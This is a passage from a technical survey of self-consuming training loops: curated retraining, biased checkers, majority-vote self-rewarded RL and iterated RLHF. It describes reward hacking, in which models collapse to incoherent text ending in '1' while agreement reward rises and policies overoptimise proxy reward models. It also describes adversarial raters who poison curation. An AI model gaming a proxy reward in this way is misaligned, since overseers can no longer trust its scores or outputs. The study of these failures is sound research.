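Their convergence theorem says which of these fixed points the loop reaches. It is the starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs:

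p_*(x) = p_0(x) / P_0(r = r*) if r(x) = r*, and 0 otherwise

P_0(r = r*) is the probability that the starting model produces an output with the top reward. By the end of retraining, all outputs with a lower reward have disappeared, however common or accurate they were. Outputs that share the top reward keep their relative frequencies, so if one was three times as common as another at the start, it still is at the end.

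The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The model can represent any distribution and fits the picks exactly, which takes unlimited data.
- The reward function is the same in every round and has an upper limit.
- The starting model already gives the top-reward outputs some probability.
- All of the training data after the start are picks from the model's own outputs.

Exact fitting matters most for rare outputs. If an emphatic phrase appeared once in a million answers and its odds doubled each round, it would appear in half of all answers after 20 rounds. In a real loop with 50,000 answers per round, the phrase would have a 95% chance of not appearing in the first round, in which case raters could not select it.

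A tiny change in the reward can also produce a limit that shares no outputs with the old one if some outputs score just below the top, as Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. For example, if two ways of stating a date have rewards of 4.00 and 3.99, the loop ends with only the first, but raising the second reward by 0.02 would make it end with only the second. Either outcome would take many rounds, since a difference of 0.01 changes the odds by only 1% per round. Over a few rounds, large differences in reward matter much more than exactly which output scores highest.

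### Adding reference data to every round

Developers rarely train on selected outputs alone. Suppose a fraction α of the data in each round comes from a fixed reference source, such as human text or saved outputs of the starting model, and the rest are picks. The update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) × (share of x among the picks)

In the "certain" example, let half of the data be reference answers, 20% of which include the word. If p is the current share, the picks contain it with probability 2p/(1 + p). A fixed point must then satisfy

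p = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2p/(1 + p)

which simplifies to p² − 0.1p − 0.1 = 0, and the positive solution is p = 0.37. The share rises to 27% after one round and 36% after five, and it settles at 37%. Fresh data therefore limit the drift but do not remove it, since the reward pushes the share up again in every round. The outcome depends heavily on how much reference data there is:

| Reference share of each round's data | Final share of "certain" answers |
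|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 22% |

Zhao and colleagues found the general formula for a large K:

p(x) = α p_ref(x) / (1 − (1 − α) e^{r(x)} / c)

where c is the average of e^r at the fixed point (1.37 in the example with half reference data). If the reference data contain some outputs with the top reward, their theorem covers any α above zero. For a finite K, their proof of convergence needs α to be greater than (K − 1)/K. That means over half of the data when raters choose between two outputs and over three quarters when they choose among four. Below that level, whether the loop always converges is an open question.

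Above that threshold, reference data also prevent small changes in the rewards from causing large changes in the model. If no reward changes by more than η, the model's distribution moves by at most ηρ / (4(1 − ρ)), where ρ = K(1 − α). With K = 2 and three quarters reference data (α = 0.75), ρ is 0.5. A change of 0.1 in the rewards could then shift at most 2.5% of the probability, however many times the model is retrained.

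Ferbach and colleagues tested the mixture on CIFAR-10 with two real pictures for every selected one, again rewarding the classifier's confidence. The classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then leveled off. This agrees with the theory, but the ten classes were equally common in the real data, which made the reference source close to ideal. If every reference answer included "certain", the same mixing would raise the share of answers that include the word.

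### A checker that is slightly wrong

A program that accepts or rejects outputs also selects training data, and it can add knowledge the model lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an informative but imperfect checker. They used linear regression, where each observation is y = x·θ* + noise and the task is to estimate the unknown coefficients θ*.

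Their checker has a range of plausible coefficients, a ball with center θ_c and radius r. The ball contains the truth, but its center is off by a distance Δ, the checker's bias. The checker accepts a data point if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where σ_c is an allowance for noise. The developer fits the model once to real data. In each later round the model generates new points, the checker rejects some of them, and the developer refits the model to the rest without using the real data again.

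One round of retraining on filtered outputs can improve the model's estimate. A model trained on little real data has a large random error, and the checker rejects many of the points that reflect it. Filtering therefore lowers the variance of the estimate but adds some of the checker's bias. Yi and colleagues proved that the estimate improves overall when this bias is small and the checker has accepted enough points.

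Over many rounds the bias wins. Their convergence theorem states that, for a suitably designed loop, there is a constant ρ between 0 and 1 such that

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^{2k} E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σ ρ^{2(k−j)−1} / n_j

where the sum runs over the rounds j before round k. Here p is the number of coefficients, σ² is the noise variance and n_j is the number of accepted points per direction in round j. The first term is the influence of the original real data, which shrinks by a constant factor each round. The second is sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted points grows without limit. The estimate then converges to θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call the checker's "knowledge center". A stricter checker, with a smaller r, gets the model there faster but does not change the destination.

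An example with a single number shows both phases. Suppose the true value is 10 and the checker accepts anything between 9 and 13, a range centered on 11. The model starts with an estimate of 9, and its outputs scatter around the estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The checker rejects the half that fall below 9. The accepted outputs average 9.8, which becomes the new estimate. The next three rounds give 10.2, 10.4 and 10.5, and by the tenth round the estimate is 10.9. The error falls from 1 to less than 0.2 in two rounds, so a developer who stopped there would conclude that the checker works well, but in later rounds the error climbs back toward 1.

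The accepted range includes the truth, and the checker does not score 11 any higher than 10. The estimate drifts because the refitted model again scatters its outputs evenly around it, so in every round some fall below the boundary at 9 and few exceed the one at 13. Ferbach and colleagues instead assumed a model that could learn the exact distribution of the accepted outputs, in which case a yes-or-no filter would remove the rejected ones once and then change nothing. The end point of a filtered loop therefore depends on how the model generalizes as well as on the filter.

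The theorem applies to a linear model of the correct form, with synthetic inputs arranged along perpendicular directions. In 60-round simulations with a biased checker, the estimates converged to the checker's center as predicted, and further tests with randomly chosen inputs gave similar results. With an unbiased checker, filtered retraining consistently beat unfiltered retraining.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs. In each round they kept the 10% of images that a second network, the checker, scored as most realistic. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. The best retrained model reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without filtering, quality fell severely. Checkers trained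 on fewer real digits gave smaller gains that stopped early or reversed.

Their language experiment is weaker evidence about bias. They fine-tuned SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, to summarize news stories. Over 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose and then leveled off, but made no real progress without the filter. Because the filter compared each summary with a correct answer, the experiment could not show whether a language model would drift toward a checker's mistakes. The theorem also assumes that the checker has a consistent bias. The section "Rewarding a verdict that no one checks" covers the separate error thresholds for reinforcement learning with checkers that err at random.

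### What a stable source of real data steadies the loop to

The original real data lose their influence in the regression loop because they enter only once. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed in July 2026 how much changes if a little real data arrives in every round. In the part of the paper on language models, a fraction λ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed real source. The synthetic data are plain samples, without any selection. If P* is the distribution of the real data and the model fits each round's data exactly, then

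P_t − P* = λ^t (P_0 − P*)

For any fixed λ below 1, the model converges to the real-data distribution. Suppose the word "certain" appears in 90% of a model's answers but 20% of those in the real data, and only a tenth of each round's training data is real. The gap of 70 percentage points shrinks by a tenth each round, to 41 points after five rounds and 7 points after 22. The model still converges if the share of real data declines over time, provided the shares of all rounds add up to infinity.

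Keeping old data makes this much slower. If the developer adds every new batch to a growing pool, and a tenth of each batch is real, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), so the number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. The loop still converges to the real-data distribution in theory, but too slowly to matter much in practice.

This result depends on the absence of selection. With the same tenth of real data and a reward that doubles the odds of "certain", the loop settles at 84% instead of 20%. Both loops are stable, since each has a single endpoint that does not depend on the starting model. Adding the reward moves that endpoint from the real distribution to a compromise between the real distribution and whatever the reward favors. Similarly, if half of the data in each round of the one-number example were real, the estimate would settle near 10.2, between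 the truth and the checker's center of 11.

Hardt also analyzed predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, such as a video site's forecasts of viewing time. The site promotes videos with high forecasts, so people watch them more. Let f* be the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality, and let h be the current prediction. The average outcome is αf* + βh, and the site retrains with a penalty of strength δ on large predictions. The predictions then converge to

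f = α / (1 + δ − β) × f*

if the size of β is less than 1 + δ. A strong enough penalty can therefore control any amount of positive feedback. The result is f* multiplied by a constant, and Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers. Applied to confidence, this would mean good discrimination with poor calibration.

Even the ranking can change if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose two claims have true strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, α is 0.1, and there is no penalty. If β is 0.5 for the first claim and 0.8 for the second, the predictions settle at 0.12 and 0.25, which reverses the order. Hardt's analysis of uneven feedback allows for this. A reward that favors confident claims more on some topics than on others would be uneven feedback.

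### Mixed, hostile and changing preferences

So far every pick has followed one fixed reward. Suppose instead that a share w of the picks come from raters who double the odds of "certain" and the rest from raters who halve them. With a large K and no reference data, the update is

p_{t+1} = w × 2p_t / (1 + p_t) + (1 − w) × p_t / (2 − p_t)

If w, the share of picks that favor the word, is between one third and two thirds, the loop converges to 3w − 1. An even split gives 50%, and a split of 60 to 40 gives 80%. Once w reaches two thirds, the word takes over completely. Disagreement among raters can therefore stop the collapse, but the endpoint depends on the mix of raters, not on the evidence for the answers.

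In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that, under certain conditions, selection by several reward functions leads to a stable distribution spread over competing high-reward regions. This distribution satisfies a weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, each raised to a power that reflects that party's weight. *The Alignment Game* (2025) covers selection first by a model's owner and then by the public. In the large-K formula, each selection multiplies the odds, so if the owner doubled the odds of "certain" and the public halved them, the odds would not change.

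Zhao and colleagues allowed an output's score to vary from one viewing to the next. With a large K, selection then depends on the average of e^r rather than the average reward. An output that always scores 1 has an average e^r of 2.7. One that scores 2 half the time and 0 the other half has an average e^r of 4.2, so it wins even though both outputs have a mean score of 1. This selection favors outputs that some people like a great deal.

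Some raters may choose badly on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company that pays people to make bad picks on a rival's platform. They found that the outcome depends on the covariance between e^r computed with the honest raters' reward and e^r computed with the attackers'. The honest raters' average reward still rises if the covariance is positive, but if it is negative, the reward is no longer guaranteed to rise and may oscillate or settle below its maximum. Adding real data is not a sufficient defense, because the hostile picks still enter every round.

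Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, also study the case where users' preferences shift toward whatever the model currently produces. Without reference data, the model can then converge on any single output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' preferences. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, an initial preference for airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats had the same effect for cats. When 90% of each round's data was real, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

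They also proved that, with enough reference data, retraining reaches the same endpoint from any starting point. With a choice rule as sharp as the one in their experiments, however, this guarantee holds only if selected outputs make up less than one part in ten billion of the data. The experiments were stable at one part in ten, and that result is more informative about real loops than the bound.

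When models also train on each other's outputs, more human selection can be counterproductive. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, simulated two such models, each scored on its own measure of how well it served its users. When the link between the models was strong, adding more human-selected data to one lowered the other's score.

### From outputs to internal belief

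All of these theorems concern how often a model produces an output. Zhao and colleagues note that theirs also hold separately for each prompt, so x can be a complete answer to a given question, including the model's stated confidence. The theorems can therefore predict stated belief. None of the experiments measured the probability a model assigns to a claim being true, and most used images.

Applying the results to internal belief requires assuming that, in every round, the same rule connects the share of answers that assert a claim with the probability the model gives that claim on a separate test, such as P(True). The simplest such rule is that the two are equal. A successor would satisfy it if it treated its training answers as reports from an informed source and adopted their frequencies as its own probabilities. If those answers asserted a claim 20% of the time at first and 89% after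 five rounds, internal belief would also rise from 20% to 89%.

A reward for tone is not evidence about the claim, although it enters the formula as evidence would. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that p_0(x) e^{r(x)/β} has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and e^{r(x)/β} as the evidence. Five doublings multiply the odds by 32, which would be the right update for a reasoner who learned something 32 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Even a reward that tracks the truth provides its evidence only once, but the loop multiplies by it again in every round. The early rounds might then be justified, but the later ones would still produce overconfidence.

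The assumption can easily fail, because training may change the link between a model's beliefs and its outputs. One model could learn to say "certain" while still giving 1791 a probability of 60%, and another could come to treat the date as settled. If both say "certain" in 89% of their answers, the theorems describe them equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure internal belief before and after the loop, using a question format that the loop did not reward.

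Answer probabilities alone may not be enough for this, because selecting for "certain" can also raise the share of answers that name 1791. P(True) might rise too, or it might stay near 60%, and the selection model does not predict which.

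## Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer

In most of the loops so far, the reward stayed the same while the model changed. Developers can also compute the reward from the model's own answers, so that it changes along with the model. The usual way is a majority vote:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A program finds the most common final answer and treats it as correct.
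3. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. A reinforcement learning step, often GRPO, makes the rewarded answers more likely.

The method needs no answer key, so it is attractive when correct answers are expensive or unknown. Most of the research uses math problems because a program can easily check whether two final answers match.

The reward is based on a sample of the model's own answers, so it reflects the model's existing beliefs. If a model asked when a composer died gives 1791 a probability of 60%, most votes will go to 1791, and training will reward that answer even if the composer died in 1792.

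Training toward the majority answer can raise accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a math problem 40% of the time and makes 12 different mistakes 5% of the time each. The most common of 32 sampled answers is almost always right, so training toward it can bring accuracy on that problem close to 100%. If the model instead makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the same training brings accuracy close to zero.

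### How the vote moves a single belief

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, worked out the average effect of one update on a question with two possible answers. Let p be the probability of the right answer and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. As in the unrewarded loop, training on a right answer raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and training on a wrong one lowers it in proportion to p. With three answers per question, there are four cases:

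| Answers drawn | Probability | Average change in z |
|---|---|---|
| Three right | p³ | 1 − p |
| Two right, one wrong | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) |
| One right, two wrong | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p |
| Three wrong | (1 − p)³ | −p |

In the two middle cases, only the two matching answers earn a reward, hence the factor of two thirds. Multiplying each change by its probability gives +2p²(1 − p)² and −2p²(1 − p)² for these cases, so they cancel. The other two leave

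F = p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is the drift, the average push on the log-odds before multiplying by the learning rate. At p = 0.6 it is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.048. In both cases it pushes the model toward its current majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the reward came from an answer key, the average push would be p(1 − p), which is +0.24 in both cases.

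The drift is zero when the model gives an answer 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. The 50% point is unstable because any chance imbalance in the samples creates a majority, which the drift then enlarges. Learners that copy answer frequencies without a reward also end at 0% or 100%, but only through random sampling. The majority reward pushes a 60% belief upward on average from the start, so the majority rarely flips when the training steps are small.

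GRPO, by contrast, learns only from split votes, because when all three answers agree, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero. Even so, the average drift is exactly √2 times F. Larger groups of answers change the shape of the curve but not its direction.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for any number of possible answers. If the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving only that answer. The different ways of writing that answer keep their original relative frequencies, just as equally rewarded outputs do in a loop with a fixed reward.

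To see this on real problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 math problems, one at a time, rewarding confident text instead of using a vote. On 22 of them, training didn't change whether the model's top answer was right. The top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

These results describe the answers a model gives, not its internal belief, because the main experiments on voting report answers and accuracy but do not track belief with a separate test such as P(True).

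### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared training on the model's majority answers with training on true answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of math problems, sampling 32 answers per problem, and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. At its best, majority-answer training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with all three collections, and it matched training on true answers with two of them (12,000 and 919 problems).

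The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed while the model's reward for agreement jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1.

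A model that always answers 1 gets the maximum reward, since the reward depends only on whether answers to the same problem agree. But the drift formula predicts that the model will move toward each problem's own majority answer, which would make it certain of many different answers rather than of 1 for all of them. Some other effect must carry an answer from one problem to another.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried computing the majority answers once, from the original model, and using them as fixed labels throughout training. A model that always answered 1 would then earn a reward only on problems whose stored label was 1. Training was much more stable than with live voting, and accuracy was comparable. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse for three full passes, even when they judged difficulty by how strongly the model's answers agreed instead of using true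 answers.

#### The number of training problems

He and colleagues tested whether the number of training problems matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so problems in the smaller subsets were repeated more often. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the reward rose as accuracy fell. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. None of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, and all of those with 512 did.

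Their explanation is that a small subset causes only local changes. After 600 steps of training on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. This fits the explanation, but the same difference would appear if collapse had another cause, because a collapsed model has changed more.

#### Other rewards based on the model's confidence

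Voting is one of several self-assessed rewards. Others use the model's probabilities directly and reward text that the model finds likely. He and colleagues compared five such methods, including voting, and found different reward artifacts:

- Multiplying the probabilities of all tokens made answers too short, because every extra token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
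- Self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, declined slowly, as did voting.

They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of answers and strength of the KL penalty. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and it collapsed after about 1,000 steps under the most stable one.

A self-assessed reward did better where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In Countdown puzzles, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. When the model checked its own solutions, the accuracy of its rewards dipped around step 200 but recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. But the smaller base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts tested, so this method depends on how well the model follows instructions.

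#### Removing the wrong votes

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether the wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on math, rewarding agreement with the true answer, with the majority vote, or with the majority vote only on problems where the vote was correct. With ordinary voting, performance rose early and then dropped sharply, and the accuracy of the votes fell steadily before the drop. Leaving out the wrong votes stabilized training.

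This is good evidence that wrong votes are necessary for the collapse in these models. Identifying the wrong votes still requires the true labels, so Wang and colleagues asked which votes are most worth correcting. For each problem, they measured the distance between the GRPO advantages the answers would get from the vote and those they would get from the true label.

Suppose five of eight answers give the same wrong year and the other three give the right one. Correcting the label reverses every advantage, and the distance between the old and new advantages is 5.7. If none of the eight answers is right, the true label gives them all a reward of zero, so correcting the label only stops rewarding the wrong answer, and the distance is 2.8. Correcting the labels of the problems with the largest distances prevented collapse, while correcting the same number of randomly chosen problems did not.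 The method uses a small classifier to predict these large-distance problems in advance. With true labels for 20% of the problems, it consistently beat plain voting.

### Why many problems can collapse to one answer

Ding explains the effect of dataset size through parameters that many problems share. Suppose there are N problems, each with two possible answers, "+" and "−", and let z_i now be the log-odds of "+" on problem i, whether or not it is right. Then

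z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i affects only problem i, v affects every problem, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could stand for a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. With learning rate η, the average update changes z_i by

(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

The first part is the effect of training on the problem itself. It shrinks as N grows, because training returns to each problem less often. The second part comes through v, which changes with training on every problem, so it doesn't shrink.

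If the model gives "+" a probability of 60% on half the problems and 40% on the other half, the pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, and the shared part is zero. If sampling luck then raises all the log-odds by 0.1, the probabilities become about 62% and 42%, and the pushes become +0.058 and −0.037. Their average is now about +0.01, which moves every problem further toward "+".

Problems on which the model is confident dampen a shared shift instead of amplifying it. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the same shift produces an average push of −0.004, which reduces the shift. Only problems with probabilities between 21% and 79% amplify it, and the drift is strongest at those two boundaries.

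Collapse is therefore a race. Each problem's own push gradually makes it confident enough to resist, but this takes longer when there are more problems, while the shared shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. The shift wins if the number of problems exceeds roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F(a)))

Here δ is the size of the initial chance shift, a is the log-odds of each problem's preferred answer at the start, and F* = 0.096 is the largest value of the drift. In Ding's simulations, which included random sampling and actual votes, a numerator of about 2.6 fitted the results. With λ = 0.1, the formula then gives these thresholds:

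| Initial probability of each problem's preferred answer | Approximate number of problems needed for collapse |
|---|---|
| 55% | 190 |
| 60% | 370 |
| 70% | 1,900 |
| 80% | No collapse at any number |

Doubling λ would divide each threshold by four. In simulated runs above the threshold, agreement rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, chance level. Simulated models that started outside the unstable range changed no answers, even when trained ten times as long. This result also fits the stability of the easiest third of DAPO, where the model's answers agreed most at the start.

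#### A test in a small Transformer

Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The networks trained briefly on true labels, then on majority votes alone.

One version of the network had no shared direction. It processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves exchanged, and subtracted the second result from the first, which canceled anything that raised both equally. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias to the same network, 335 of 336 runs collapsed, which is strong evidence that the shared direction causes collapse in this setting. In an ordinary network, collapse also became more common as the number of problems increased. For one starting model, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512.

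The theory predicted individual cases less well. A simulation based on measurements of each starting network ranked the runs well by risk, with an AUROC of 0.87. But it predicted the more common outcome correctly in only 71% of cases, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs although the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared shift.

A reward for keeping the two answers equally common prevented collapse to a single answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network split the inputs evenly by an arbitrary rule and came to apply it with high confidence. Varied answers therefore don't prove that voting has preserved the model's original knowledge.

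Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and nobody knows what λ would be for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The formula explains why a threshold like the one that He and colleagues found could exist, but it can't yet predict that the threshold lies between 128 and 512 problems.

### When wrong votes cancel

Training on majority votes works surprisingly well, considering that wrong votes can reinforce wrong answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects eight comparisons from earlier papers. In these, training on majority votes produced 55% to 111% of the improvement that came from training on true answers. The two results above 100% came from models trained on the test questions, without their answers.

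Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at whole batches of problems. For every answer, they recorded the gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely. This let them calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same answers. They compared updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

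On five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the estimated cosine similarity between the expected updates from votes and from true labels was 0.997 to 1.013. Correcting for sampling noise can push an estimate slightly above 1, and every confidence interval included 1. The updates agreed closely even though many votes were wrong. Among 76 problems with a wrong majority answer in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the update still made right answers more likely on an estimated 82%.

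A single wrong majority vote does little damage. With at least 64 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from other problems, so the damage depends on whether errors on different problems push the model in the same direction.

#### The effect of correlated errors

Let ε be the share of problems with a wrong vote and B the number of problems in a batch. Let ρ_e be the average correlation between the errors of different problems, and ρ_g the average correlation between their true-label gradients. If R is the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the true-label update, then

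R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

where s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the true-label gradients. Uncorrelated errors add up like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of their number. The true-label gradients share a direction, so in a large batch they add up in proportion to the number itself.

For example, suppose 30% of votes are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the measured value. If the errors are uncorrelated, R is 0.22 with 256 problems and 0.08 with 2,560. If they are as correlated as the true gradients, the same increase in batch size lowers R only from 0.35 to 0.31, and R never falls below 0.30, however large the batch.

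Wilson and colleagues measured error correlations below 0.001 on Qwen3-4B-Base, about the same as for a random reward. They also changed true labels on purpose, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base show how much the pattern of errors matters:

| Reward | Share of answers with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-label update |
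|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some changed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some changed by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more changed by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Vote for the answer given most confidently | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Score from a learned reward model | Does not apply | 0.98 |
| Length of the answer | Does not apply | −0.42 |

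A reward that is wrong 20% of the time can thus be almost harmless or ruin the update. The confidence-based vote and the reward model came close to the true labels, but their confidence intervals lay below 1. Both methods favor a certain kind of answer on every problem, so their errors are partly shared.

The comparison leaves out problems where the model's answers were all right or all wrong, since true labels give no training signal there, though voting often does. Including these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base kept the estimated cosine near 1 (0.985) but raised the misdirected part of a single batch's update from 43% to 75% of the size of the true-label update. Wrong votes therefore add a lot of noise, even when that noise has no consistent direction.

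#### Differences after training

Although the updates were similar, the resulting models differed. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with true labels, using the same problems in the same order. After 20 steps, they tested both models on 500 other math problems. Single-answer accuracy had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts had risen by only 2.6 points with votes and by 9.9 with true labels.

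Rewarding the majority answer mostly made the model give the answers it already favored more consistently, but it also corrected some false beliefs. Of 66 difficult test problems where the original majority was wrong, 13 had a right majority after training. Of the 68 where the original majority was right, only 3 had a wrong majority after training. Since the model did not train on these problems, the corrections must have come from what it learned on others.

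Training on majority votes also widened the gap between how often the model's answers matched the majority and how often they were right, from 9 to 15 points. With true labels, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. The gap is not a standard measure of calibration, but its increase suggests that the model was growing overconfident well before any collapse.

### When errors stop canceling

The work of Ding and of Wilson and colleagues both depends on how the pushes from many problems add up, and can be reconciled on that basis even though it appears contradictory. In Ding's balanced model, the pushes toward "+" and "−" cancel in the shared parameter, much as uncorrelated errors cancel in a batch. A shared shift makes more votes wrong in the same direction, so the errors become correlated and stop canceling. Votes that substitute well for true labels at one step can therefore become a poor substitute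 several hundred steps later.

The lengths of the experiments fit this account. The runs by Wilson and colleagues lasted 26 steps, while the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO improved for at least 400 steps before it collapsed. Leaving out wrong votes, as Wang and colleagues did, would prevent the errors from building up.

The short runs already showed slight signs of a buildup. Between steps 3 and 11, the voting errors of different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for true-label updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The total error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, slightly faster than the 0.540 expected if the errors had no common direction. The difference was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the errors would have led to collapse. A direct test would measure the correlation between errors throughout a run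 that does collapse.

The findings on fixed labels are harder to reconcile. Wilson and colleagues found that, at step 20, votes from the original model delivered only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for votes from the current model. Yet Shafayat and colleagues got comparable accuracy and better stability from fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues measured the strength of a single update, whereas Shafayat and colleagues measured the result of a long run. Training on fixed labels may be slower, but the labels do not change when all the model's answers shift together, so they do not reinforce the shift.

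The two lines of work also favor different training data. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, because errors could accumulate when training returns to the same ones. But in the dataset-size experiment, the stable runs with 32 problems used each problem 600 times, while training on the largest subset, which used each problem about once, collapsed. Ding's account explains this by arguing that frequent repetition soon makes the model confident in its answer to each problem, and that confident answers resist a shift shared across problems.

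That confidence can still be misplaced. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and trained the model only on those. After the first 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, and the model's answers converged on the wrong ones. Its accuracy on two sets of competition problems improved anyway, so testing it on other problems would not have revealed the false beliefs that training had strengthened.

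## Repeated rounds of human-feedback training

Majority voting brings no outside information into the loop. Repeated RLHF does, because people judge new outputs in every round. In iterated RLHF, each round has four steps:

1. The current model, known as the policy, writes two answers to each prompt.
2. People, or a program standing in for them, pick the better answer.
3. The developer refits the reward model to these choices.
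4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on the new reward model, usually with a KL penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The reward model can introduce an artifact by tying raters' choices to the wrong feature. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, but the right answers in the first batch happen to contain fewer hedges. A reward model that can't check the facts may learn to penalize hedging, and the policy then stops hedging even when it is wrong. In the next round, raters reject the unhedged wrong answers, so the refitted reward model can learn that leaving out hedges does not make an answer good.

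New comparisons don't help if the raters themselves prefer unhedged answers. If they pick an answer with the word "certain" twice as often as one without it, more data only makes the reward model match that preference more precisely.

### Overoptimisation across four rounds

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while its answers get worse by the standard the reward model was meant to capture. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tracked it through four rounds. They replaced the human raters with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to measure the true preference exactly. In each round, the gold model compared answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a smaller, 70-million-parameter reward model on those comparisons and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps.

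They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next, running nearly all of them with eight random seeds:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Reward model | Latest model, average score of all models, lowest score of all models, or one model with averaged weights | Combining models gave little benefit at 70 million parameters |
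| Policy at the start of a round | Original policy, latest policy, or a point between earlier policies | The original policy was most robust |

The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original policy kept a positive gold score even at that distance. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and all still showed some overoptimisation.

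Keeping all the preference data means each reward model takes more compute to train, so combining old reward models instead would be useful. By the fourth round, using the average or lowest score from 160-million-parameter reward models came close to the result of training on all the data.

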